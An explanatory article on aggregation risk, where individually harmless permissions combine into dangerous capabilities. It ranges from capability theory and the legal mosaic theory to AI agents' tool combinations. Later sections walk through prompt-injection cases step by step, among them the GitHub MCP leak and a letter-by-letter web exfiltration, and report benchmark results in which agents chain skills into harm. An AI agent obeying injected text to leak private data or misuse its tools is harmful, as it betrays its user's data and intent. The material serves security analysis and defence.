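# Aggregation Risk: When Individually Harmless Permissions Combine into a Dangerous Capability

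## Permissions, what they make possible, and a worked example

Aggregation risk is the risk that several permissions, each harmless on its own, together let their holder do serious damage. A permission, or grant, is a right to perform one kind of action, such as reading a file or sending mail. Both people and programs hold permissions, including AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by operating other software. The risk is much older than AI. Banks have long kept any one clerk from both entering and approving a payment, because each task is routine on its own but a clerk who could do both could steal money.

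The risk is hard to manage because reviewers usually assess permissions one at a time, while the harm a permission can do often depends on what else the holder already has. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one function that reads files and another that sends requests to web addresses. Each function passes its own security check, but an agent with both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server. In the paper's second case, the data stays inside the organisation. A database function that handles Confidential data supplies a planning function whose policy carries only the lighter controls for Internal data, so the planning function processes Confidential data without the controls it requires.

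Most guards that monitor agents at work inspect each action in isolation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats a sequence of approved steps as if someone had approved the whole sequence. The paper describes the problem as a new form of a classical fact of computer security, that a system made of secure parts may not itself be secure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sets out seven requirements for controlling what agents may do. Existing mechanisms do worst on the requirement to limit what an agent can piece together from sources it is allowed to consult individually.

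### Permission and authority

A list of permissions does not show what its holder can do. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, made this point with a distinction between permission and authority. The thesis concerns object capabilities, which are references inside a computer system that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. A permission settles what a program may do to the things it can reach directly. Authority is everything the holder can bring about with its permissions, including through other programs and people. (Miller wrote about programs; the extension to people is a small step.)

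In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having the permission. That authority depends on Alice's permission to write to the file, Bob's permission to message her, and her habit of doing as he asks, which isn't on any list of permissions.

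How, then, should a reviewer check that Bob can never affect some protected thing? Miller compares several methods:

- Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial and unsafe, because it misses every indirect route.
- Working out exactly what Bob will be able to cause is intractable, since the answer depends on the behaviour of every program along the way.
- Assuming that every program will do anything its permissions allow is easy and safe, but it condemns many arrangements that are in fact fine.
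- Taking into account the known behaviour of some of the programs is also safe, provided the knowledge is right, and it condemns fewer.

Miller favours the last. Its drawback is that somebody has to know how those programs behave, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that knowledge.

The gap between the two notions can be very wide. Miller and Shapiro's earlier paper *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names as text. To turn names into files, the program must be able to open any file the user could have named, so it runs with the user's whole authority over the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes only those to the program. The result is the same, but `cat` needs access only to those two files. An agent that works under an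 employee's account is in the same position as `cp`.

Under the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in security engineering, each program should have only the privileges its task requires. Miller notes that "privilege" here could mean either permission or authority. The ambiguity matters a good deal for aggregation risk because an agent can have very few permissions but a great deal of authority. Miller defined both terms informally. A decade later, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

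### Tools, skills and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. As Granados (2026) describes it, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar and sending the mail. A tool is a function that an AI agent can call to act outside its own text. In the cycle Surapani and colleagues describe, the surrounding software shows the model a description of each available tool. The model then writes a structured call with the tool's name and the details to fill in. The software executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before it decides what to do next. Giving an agent a tool therefore gives it a permission, or several if the tool can do several kinds of thing.

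Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), which a July 2026 version has since replaced, required users to understand and explicitly consent to access to their data. A user can consent to an agent reading customer records, and separately to it sending mail, without considering the two permissions together. An agent's permissions can also change after review. A reviewer may approve an agent to read a calendar, and the agent may later gain access to mail, files or payments. It can then do more, although nobody has changed its code.

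Agents also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for a kind of task, such as auditing files or managing access rights. Developers share skills through public registries, much as they share software libraries. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that vetting generally examines each skill alone. However, an agent uses several skills within one task, and one skill's output is still in the model's context when it starts the next.

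Prompt injection makes these permissions more dangerous because it can make an agent act against its user's wishes. Someone hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in a web page, an email or a tool's result. It uses "prompt injection" alone for any case in which a system treats an attacker's content as instructions. It distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction need not ask for anything that a safety rule forbids. For example, "Forward this file to the following address" is a normal office request, but it can be harmful when it comes from an attacker.

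Surapani and colleagues describe one such case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials and pays. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Prompt injection lets anyone who can put text in front of an agent use that agent's authority, at least some of the time.

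### Conjunction, chaining and quantity

A new capability can arise from a set of permissions by conjunction or by chaining.

In a conjunction, an outcome needs several permissions at once. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, writes such dependencies as rules that take effect only when all their preconditions are present. The paper's example is an agent that books a trip. Comparing prices requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, and having only two of these achieves no part of the comparison. Spera proves that two agents may reach a forbidden result by pooling what they have, even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case takes two preconditions and one rule. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known the underlying mathematics for decades; the paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents.

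A reviewer who tested every pair of permissions would catch that smallest case but miss a rule with three preconditions. Testing every triple would miss a rule with four. Schneider and colleagues give an example from network rules, where each tool may run only in certain zones. One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone allows all three. This failure is an incompatibility rather than a harm, but it shows that checking every pair can miss a problem with the full set.

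In chaining, the result of one permitted action becomes the input of the next. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, combines them in a summary and emails it to a distribution list. Every call is authorised, but the email contains salary data meant for internal use, and the summary no longer looks like the spreadsheet whose use the company restricted. Xie and colleagues study a form of chaining they call capability flow, in which a read-only skill finds a target and another skill acts on it. Combined skills did harm in up to about a third of trials, compared with almost none for single skills.

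Real cases often combine conjunction and chaining. In the salary example, the agent needs both the spreadsheet and the mail function, and the data must also pass from one to the other. The difference still matters to a reviewer, who can check a pure conjunction by comparing the list of permissions against each rule once. Chaining requires the reviewer to apply the rules again to the results of the first pass, because one outcome may supply what another rule needs, including powers that nobody granted the holder.

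Aggregation risk differs from the risk of using a single permission many times. An agent that is allowed to send mail and sends ten thousand messages is doing more of what the reviewer approved. The damage can be severe, but the reviewer could have foreseen it from that one permission, and a cap on the number of messages would contain it. A cap doesn't help against an agent that can both read secrets and send mail, because one message is enough to leak a secret. The distinction is not always clear. Surapani and colleagues recall an old attack on statistical databases in which a series of apparently safe queries discloses a protected value. The attacker uses only one permission repeatedly, but the harm comes from combining the answers.

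### An office agent with six grants

Suppose a company runs an office agent and has approved six grants for it, on separate occasions and each for a sensible reason.

| Grant | What the agent may do | Why it looks harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| R | Read customer records | The records stay inside the company |
| W | Read web pages | The pages are public |
| M | Send mail outside | The agent has nothing confidential to send |
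| E | Edit scripts | An edit does nothing until someone approves it |
| A | Approve edits | Somebody else has to write them |
| J | Start the job that runs approved scripts | The job runs only what has passed approval |

The company has two forbidden outcomes, meaning results that the people granting permissions have decided must not be reachable. LEAK is the arrival of customer records in an outsider's hands. RUN is the execution of code of the agent's own choosing under the job's account, the identity whose permissions the job uses while it runs. Three rules connect the grants to these outcomes:

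- R + W + M gives LEAK. A web page can carry an injected instruction, the records are what the attacker wants, and mail takes them out.
- E + A + J gives RUN. The agent writes a script, approves its own edit and starts the job.
- RUN gives R and M, because the job's account can read customer records and send mail.

The first two rules are conjunctions. The third makes chaining possible, since it turns an outcome back into grants that other rules can use.

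No single grant triggers a rule, and neither does any of the 15 pairs. Of the 20 triples, only {R, W, M} and {E, A, J} are unsafe. A larger set is unsafe whenever it contains either of these triples. The full count, including the empty set, follows.

| Grants held | Possible sets | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
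| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 49 | 15 |

A quicker way to count the 49 safe sets is to multiply. A safe set must lack at least one of R, W and M, which leaves seven possible selections from those three grants. Likewise, there are seven from E, A and J, and 7 × 7 = 49. A reviewer who checks all six grants and all 15 pairs performs 21 checks, finds nothing wrong and approves the full set, which makes both forbidden outcomes possible. Checking the 20 triples as well would expose the problem here. For an agent with 100 grants, there are 161,700 triples, and checking them all would still miss an outcome that needed four grants.

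The third rule doesn't increase the number of unsafe sets, because RUN is already forbidden, but it changes what some of those sets can do. An agent with only E, A, J and W has no direct permission to read customer records or send mail. But it can run a script under an account that does both, and with W it then has everything LEAK requires. Eleven of the 64 sets reach LEAK, three of them only through RUN. The job's account corresponds to Alice in Miller's illustration, and the agent to Bob.

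These counts depend on rules that include judgements about behaviour. The rules assume that the agent leaks records only when following instructions in an outsider's text, and that such text reaches it only through web pages. They assume that W cannot send data out, although a real browser can put data in the address it requests. They also assume that colleagues who hold a permission the agent lacks, such as the right to start the job, check what they are about to run. A more cautious company might decide that R and M are enough for a leak, because the agent could mail a record to the wrong person. One of the 15 pairs would then fail, pairwise review would catch it, and the number of safe sets would drop from 49 to 42.

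## The mosaic theory: harmless facts that reveal a secret together

The counts for the office agent depend on rules that somebody wrote in advance. Officials who guard state secrets have long faced the same problem with facts instead of permissions, usually without such rules. The mosaic theory holds that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. The US government uses this theory in court to justify withholding a fact that would do no damage by itself. Judges then have to decide how much the government must show about the other facts an adversary could combine with it.

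### The rule for classifying a compilation

*Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) set the rules US agencies follow to classify documents. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) issued a notice on appeals under it.

Section 1.7(e) of the order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. Those standards require the information to be under the government's control and to concern one of eight subjects, such as military operations or intelligence methods. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to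 cause. The order forbids classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

Suppose an air base publishes its fuel deliveries, and its housing office publishes a list of family homes about to fall vacant. A reader who compares the two can work out that a squadron will leave in the second week of May. An official may classify the two lists as a compilation, although each remains unclassified on its own, because the date concerns military operations, the official can describe the damage from its disclosure, and neither list contains it. This is a conjunction, like the rule that R, W and M together give LEAK. A binder of fifty press releases doesn't qualify on size alone.

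Most disputes over the theory arise under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records and requires the agency to cite an exemption if it refuses. Some exemptions cover unclassified records, so agencies make mosaic arguments about those too.

### What courts have accepted as proof

The case law begins with Victor Marchetti, who worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and had signed a secrecy agreement. In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against his disclosing classified information he had learned on the job. Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth wrote that the significance of one item may depend on knowing many others, so a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view. He concluded that judges were poorly equipped to review classification.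 The signed agreement and the fact of classification were enough for the court, and the CIA did not have to explain what any item would reveal in combination with others. In a sequel, *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*, Haynsworth again based the injunction on the secrecy agreement, which makes *Marchetti* a weak precedent against people who never signed one.

The image of a mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. It relied on sworn statements from defence officials, some seen only by the judges,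 and held that even confirming whose messages the agency had intercepted could expose its methods. The plaintiffs therefore could not find out whether they had been targets, so they could not pursue their claims against the agency.

Congress had already tried to make judges examine secrecy claims more closely. In 1974 it amended the Freedom of Information Act so that courts would decide classification disputes afresh and could inspect the documents in private. In practice, according to *Exemption 1*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's 2009 guide to the Act, the D.C. Circuit rules for an agency if its affidavits (sworn written statements) are reasonably specific and there is no evidence of bad faith. By one account of that standard, an agency needs little "beyond a plausible assertion" that it classified the information properly. Agencies sometimes fall short. In 1998 the same court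 sent a case back because the FBI's declaration didn't connect the documents at issue to the general standards for secrecy.

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers behind MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom a statute allowed the CIA's director to protect. It let the CIA withhold the institutions' names too, because the name of a university might help a foreign intelligence service identify the researcher. It accepted the director's judgement as proof of this risk, because he, unlike the judges, was familiar with the whole picture.

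After the attacks of September 2001, the government applied the theory to whole categories of people and proceedings. One order closed every immigration hearing that officials had marked as of special interest to the terrorism investigation. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit accepted that scattered facts could help terrorists, but it required reasons for closing each particular hearing and objected that the government's argument had no obvious limit. Weeks later, the Third Circuit upheld the same order in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. It accepted much the same argument from the government but conceded that the danger was partly speculative.

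In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold the names of people detained in the investigation. The majority relied on declarations from counterterrorism officials, who said that a full list would show al-Qaeda how the investigation was proceeding. Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that the majority had filled gaps in the government's case with its own assumptions. Courts have remained receptive to such claims. In a 2017 ruling cited in a later edition of the Department of Justice guide, a judge found it reasonable that printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, could reveal national security information "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation".

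*Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows more clearly than most how far a court will accept a mosaic argument. Ryan Shapiro and others had asked the FBI for the records it created while processing earlier information requests. The FBI may lawfully answer "No Records" about a file it holds if the file belongs to a narrow class that includes records of informants. The search slip behind such an answer could reveal that the file exists. Withholding only the revealing slips would have the same effect, because the requester would know why they were missing. The FBI therefore refused to release any processing records from the previous 25 years that concerned requests for investigative files.

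Judge Randolph Moss had rejected that policy in 2016. The Justice Department had used the exclusion 145 times in a year, in 0.23% of the requests it processed, and Moss wrote that the FBI was trying to "amass a haystack in which to hide" those few cases. The FBI returned with a narrower claim covering 42 "No Records" answers to Shapiro, and explained how they fitted into a large group of requests about animal-rights extremism, one of its domestic terrorism priorities. One set of 81 requests alone named 64 related people, organisations, incidents and publications. The FBI argued only that the slips would disclose something in combination with what was already public, and did not claim that they would do so by themselves, even all together. Moss accepted this claim. The agency had to show logically how release might help someone evade the law, a burden he described as "modest".

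In the same opinion, Moss considered a second mosaic claim, about the file numbers on 122 pages. The FBI said the numbers would let extremists draw a "heat map" of where it investigated most. Moss agreed that the exemption could cover such numbers in theory, but he could not tell from the evidence whether these numbers posed that risk. A plausible account of how information could be combined was therefore not always enough. For the 42 answers, the FBI had also identified a limited group of records and the larger body of information they belonged to.

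### A claim that is hard to refute

Moss said the theory has "little or no limit", since almost anything an agency does could be a tiny piece of some mosaic. Critics had made this complaint for years. David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), accepted the basic idea but argued that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer who litigated secrecy cases for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory could justify withholding practically anything.

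Mosaic claims are hard to refute because of their logical form. An agency asserts that some set of other facts, combined with the requested one, reveals a secret. A single example would prove this, but the agency can say that the example is itself secret. To refute the claim, a requester would have to rule out every possible set, including sets of facts the requester has never seen. Pozen concluded that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely than they had been.

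The government replies that an explanation detailed enough to satisfy a sceptic would complete the mosaic for its adversaries, and that nobody can prove a future harm. Courts have largely agreed. According to the Justice Department's guide, the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that any account of such harm is speculative to some extent, and that judges would overstep if they demanded proof of actual harm. A judge can read the sensitive part of the explanation in private, as Moss did in *Shapiro*, but courts dislike doing this because the other side cannot point out mistakes.

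Both sides have a point, but the reply is stronger when the agency's claim is narrow. If an agency names a limited set of records and the kind of secret they would expose, it has given the judge a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Saying only that small facts can matter doesn't do this, and if courts accepted it as sufficient, the exemption would cover everything.

Disclosing too much and withholding too much can both do harm, as a dispute in 2026 shows. On 30 July the Pentagon took down the links to 25 years of annual reports by the office that independently assesses weapons tests. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. The premise is reasonable, because a tool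 that reads and cross-references thousands of pages makes any mosaic easier to assemble. However, the same reports tell Congress and the public which weapons work. Two members of Congress wrote in a letter that publication helps ensure critical deficiencies are fixed before they injure or kill service members, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

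The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, pointed out that one statute requires the office to produce an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on circulation, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. POGO also found that on 17 August the reports were still on the same website for anyone who had their addresses. The removal therefore made the reports harder for casual readers to find but did little to stop a determined adversary, who could have saved copies at any time in the previous 25 years.

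Courts have also used mosaic reasoning against the government, to limit searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a month of GPS tracking of a suspect's car was a search, even though each trip took place in public view. A person's movements over a month reveal habits and associations that no single trip does. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2012 on a different ground, that the police had physically attached a GPS device to the car.

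### Quantity and inference in databases

Researchers working on military databases in the 1980s needed a more exact test than a judge's sense of plausibility, because a program had to decide which queries to answer. Their standard example was the telephone directory of a secret agency. Anyone may learn a single employee's number, but the full directory is secret because it shows the agency's size and organisation. No single entry makes the collection secret, so a database designer who limits each person to, say, 50 entries has no good reason to prefer 50 to 40 or 60. Two people with 50 entries each can also pool them, much as someone can split a dangerous request to an AI model into harmless questions.

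Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989) that many supposed cases of aggregation were inference problems, in which someone can derive secret information from open information. Suppose the names of employees and the list of salaries are open, but who earns what is secret. The database can store the link between names and salaries separately and restrict access to it. Aggregation proper covers only cases like the directory, in which the quantity of data itself makes the collection sensitive.

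The distinction helps in reading section 1.7(e), which is mainly a rule about inference because it requires an additional relationship. An official classifying the directory under it would have to name what the bulk reveals, such as the size of a department. Officials and designers who can name the secret can also look for the items that give it away. When nobody can name it, they can fall back on limiting the quantity of information.

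Inference can be hard to block even when everybody knows exactly what the secret is. Suppose a company with 40 employees lets its managers query a salary database for totals but never for individual salaries. The database refuses any query about a group of fewer than five people. It also refuses groups of more than 35, because a manager could otherwise subtract a large group's total from the company's. A manager wants to know what the only woman in the legal department earns, and asks two permitted questions:

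| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the legal department | 8 | 560,000 |
| Men in the legal department | 7 | 468,000 |
| Difference: the one woman | 1 | 92,000 |

Each answer alone gives only a total, from which the manager can calculate an average of 70,000 or about 66,900, but the two together give one woman's salary exactly. *The Tracker* (1979), by Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, is named after the padding groups that make such attacks work. It showed that limits on group size almost never protect a database. Most databases also contain a "general tracker", a group that lets an attacker work out the statistics of any other group, however small. These trackers are usually easy to find.

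A better-protected database could log its answers and check what they reveal together. Each total is an equation whose unknowns are the employees' salaries. If salaries can be any numbers, the answers reveal one person's salary if and only if someone can add and subtract multiples of the equations until only that salary is left. A program can check this before the database answers the next question, which makes it an exact test for combination that courts have not had.

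The test still misses near-disclosures, such as learning that a salary lies between 91,000 and 93,000. The program also can't account for what a manager has learned elsewhere. If the seven men in the legal department have told the manager what they earn, the first answer is enough. Refusals can also leak information, as the FBI feared with its search slips. A manager who understands the test can learn something from which questions it blocks. Rules that depend on what a person has already seen, such as the Chinese Wall policy for financial advisers, also require a complete record of that access.

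### Differential privacy: a budget for combined releases

Differential privacy avoids the need to know what the recipient knows. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the approach in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). The database adds random noise to every answer, so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let Q be the randomised procedure that produces an answer. Q has privacy loss at most ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

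Pr[Q(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[Q(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. If a reader is weighing two possibilities for that record, such as whether or not a customer has missed a payment, the answer can shift the odds between them by at most a factor of about 1.105.

The losses add up. Suppose the database gives two answers, each with fresh noise. The probability of seeing both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Changing one record alters each factor by at most exp(ε), so it alters the product by at most exp(ε) × exp(ε) = exp(2ε). This is true even if the reader chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because the bound on the second answer holds for any question. Likewise, k releases, each with loss ε, have a total loss of at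 most kε.

A company could therefore set a total budget of 1 and answer ten questions at 0.1 each. Someone who began with even odds about a customer's record could end with odds of at most exp(1), about 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence. Once the ten answers are out, the database must stop. (Later theorems show that with many releases the loss usually grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of k, if one accepts a small probability of exceeding the bound.)

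Noise makes an answer less accurate, and the amount needed depends on how much one record can change the answer. Changing one record moves a count of customers by at most 1, so for a loss of ε = 0.1, noise with an average size of 1/ε = 10 is enough. If the company caps salaries at 200,000, one record can move a salary total by that amount, so the same loss requires noise that averages 2 million. That much noise defeats the attack on the legal department, but it also makes the department's total useless. For a company with 100,000 employees and a payroll of 7 billion, the same noise is an error of about 0.03%.

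The theorem also limits only what the answers reveal about an individual record. Differential privacy is designed to let through facts about the group, such as a squadron's departure date, so it would not have helped the air base hide that date.

For individual records, though, the bound covers every combination of answers, including ones nobody has thought of, because the harm is a single quantity, the change in the odds about one record. Combining releases can't raise it above the sum of their separate losses. The bound on each release also holds whatever the recipient already knows or later does with the answer. Enforcing the budget requires one keeper who holds the data, adds the noise and counts every release. If two hospitals publish statistics about the same patients, the losses still add up, but both hospitals might be unaware of the total.

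The company in the worked example could use this to address part of its problem by replacing grant R, reading customer records, with permission to ask for noisy counts. Even if the agent then mailed every answer to an outsider, the total privacy loss for any one customer would stay within the budget, whatever else the agent found on the web.

The other grants don't work this way. E, A and J each do no harm alone, so their individual harms add up to zero, yet together they give RUN. The company also has no equivalent of noise, because an approval either lets a script run or doesn't. And an action can change what its holder can do next, as RUN does, whereas a noisy count leaves the database unchanged.

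Choosing better risk scores can't solve the problem either, because no fixed scores allow every safe set of grants and block every unsafe one. Suppose the company gives each grant a score and allows any set whose total is within a limit. To block both dangerous triples, {R, W, M} and {E, A, J}, it must make each total more than the limit, so all six grants together total more than twice the limit. But swapping M and E gives {R, W, E} and {M, A, J}, which are both safe. The company can allow both only if each totals at most the limit, so the same six grants must total at most twice the limit, which is a contradiction.

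A cruder budget that counts every grant as 1 and sets the limit at 2 still blocks every unsafe set, but it allows only 22 of the company's 49 safe sets.

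## How harmless tools combine inside one AI agent, and how often

In the first rule of the worked example, reading customer records (R), reading web pages (W) and sending mail outside (M) together give LEAK. Developers of AI agents call this combination the lethal trifecta, a name from Willison's blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The post lists the three parts as access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out.

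Prompt injection makes the combination dangerous. It works because the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence, and the model cannot reliably identify the source of each instruction.

One tool can supply more than one of the three parts. A tool that reads email provides both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to an inbox. Almost any tool that contacts the internet can carry data out, even by requesting an image. A reviewer therefore has to check which parts each tool supplies. Willison notes that when researchers report such a leak in a single product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which the data leaves. But when a user connects tools from several vendors, no vendor is responsible for the whole set.

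### A leak from private repositories, step by step

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak that researchers at the security company Invariant Labs staged with demonstration accounts. GitHub is a website where developers store code in public and private repositories. Its official Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives an agent tools for working with these repositories.

1. A user with one public repository and several private ones connects an agent to the account.
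2. An attacker files an issue, normally a bug report, in the public repository. GitHub lets anyone do this. The issue contains instructions addressed to an AI agent.
3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent fetches the issues and follows the attacker's instructions.
5. It reads the private repositories, as the user's credentials allow.
6. It writes what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

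The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

Each tool worked as described, for an account authorized to use it. Reading private repositories is safe if the agent can't send what it reads to outsiders, posting in public is safe if the agent has read nothing private, and reading strangers' bug reports is safe if the agent can't act on them. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

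The agent software asked the user to confirm each call by default, but many users switch to "Always Allow". Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may touch only one repository per session, which would stop it from combining access to several. GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. That would catch a leaked password but not a salary or a relocation plan, because neither looks like a password.

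### When one tool supplies two parts

Researchers kept finding leaks of this kind in 2026. The security company PromptArmor describes one in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. It attributes the leak to the properties of the systems connected to the agent, and calls the agent's own capabilities benign "in isolation".

Willison reported a July 2026 case that bears directly on the worked example. Anthropic's Claude had a tool for fetching web pages that could not open an address the model had made up, but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message asking AI assistants to find their user's profile by following the letters. The site's logs then recorded the user's name, home city and employer, letter by letter. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

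The same tool brought the attacker's text in and sent the data out. The company's rules are based on the assumption that W, reading web pages, cannot send data out. If it can, R and W are enough for LEAK, and the number of safe sets drops from 49 to 42.

Defences have improved as well. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent in July 2026 with hidden instructions that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could recognise a malicious software package presented as an ordinary step in project setup. Human approval is a weak alternative. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command among routine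 requests.

### How common the ingredients are

Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public Model Context Protocol servers in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025). They divided a leak into stages that match the trifecta: one tool takes in the attacker's text, another collects private data and another sends it out. They found 1,062 tools (8.7%) that an attacker could use in such a chain, spread over 370 servers (27.2%). These figures measure the supply of tools, not how many people connect one agent to all the necessary kinds.

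*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs of skills that could be dangerous together, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network, which counts as possible data theft.

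By this test, 869 of the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs contained one when the two skills were put together. That figure greatly overestimates the real risk because the program checked for words as well as code, so a skill whose documentation mentioned calling an outside service could count as having network access.

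To correct for this, the researchers sampled 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models gave opinions on every case, and a person made the final judgement. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. If the same share applies to pairs, about 4% of all pairs of individually safe skills carry a real risk. The estimate depends on the judgement of one person, who saw the models' opinions first.

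Even at a rate of 4%, someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have an average of about 1.8 risky pairs among the 45 possible. But people don't install skills at random, and a risky pair does nothing unless an agent uses it.

Wang and colleagues tested that last step separately. They asked six models to download a script and run it, changing only the skills listed in the models' instructions. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills listed, 12 of 18 with a pair of unrelated skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair that fitted the request. The fitting pair therefore didn't make the models more willing. The models had no tools to run, so the test measured only their willingness to comply. The request also stated the harmful act explicitly, so combining skills could add little.

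### Three ways one skill can lead another into harm

A combination can matter more when nobody asks for the harm. Xie and colleagues built a set of tests, SCR-Bench, to study what passes from one skill to the next in such cases. They write the risk of a path, meaning a sequence of skills used in a given task, as

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. If an agent passes one skill's findings to another in 40% of tasks, and half of those tasks end badly, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A safeguard can reduce either factor. SCR-Bench measures only their product, by counting how often harm occurs.

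Small risks add up when there are many paths. With N paths of average risk r, the chance that at least one does harm is roughly 1 − (1 − r)^N. Ten skills allow 90 ordered pairs, so a risk of 0.1% per pair gives about an 8.6% chance of harm overall. Xie and colleagues offer this formula as a way of accounting for risk, but it assumes that failures are independent, and real failures aren't.

In **capability flow**, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, a read-only skill might list the folders that hold payroll files, and a file-sharing skill might then open one of them to outsiders. Xie and colleagues wrote 150 such cases and ran each five times per condition on nine models. They counted a trial as harmful only if the second skill changed the test environment in a way that affected the target the first skill had found.

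No harm occurred in trials where the agent had neither skill or only the finding skill. The average harm rate was 1.4% with only the acting skill, and 33.6% with both skills and a neutrally worded task. Explicitly telling the agent to use both skills in sequence raised the rate only to 35.9%, so most of the harm didn't depend on that instruction.

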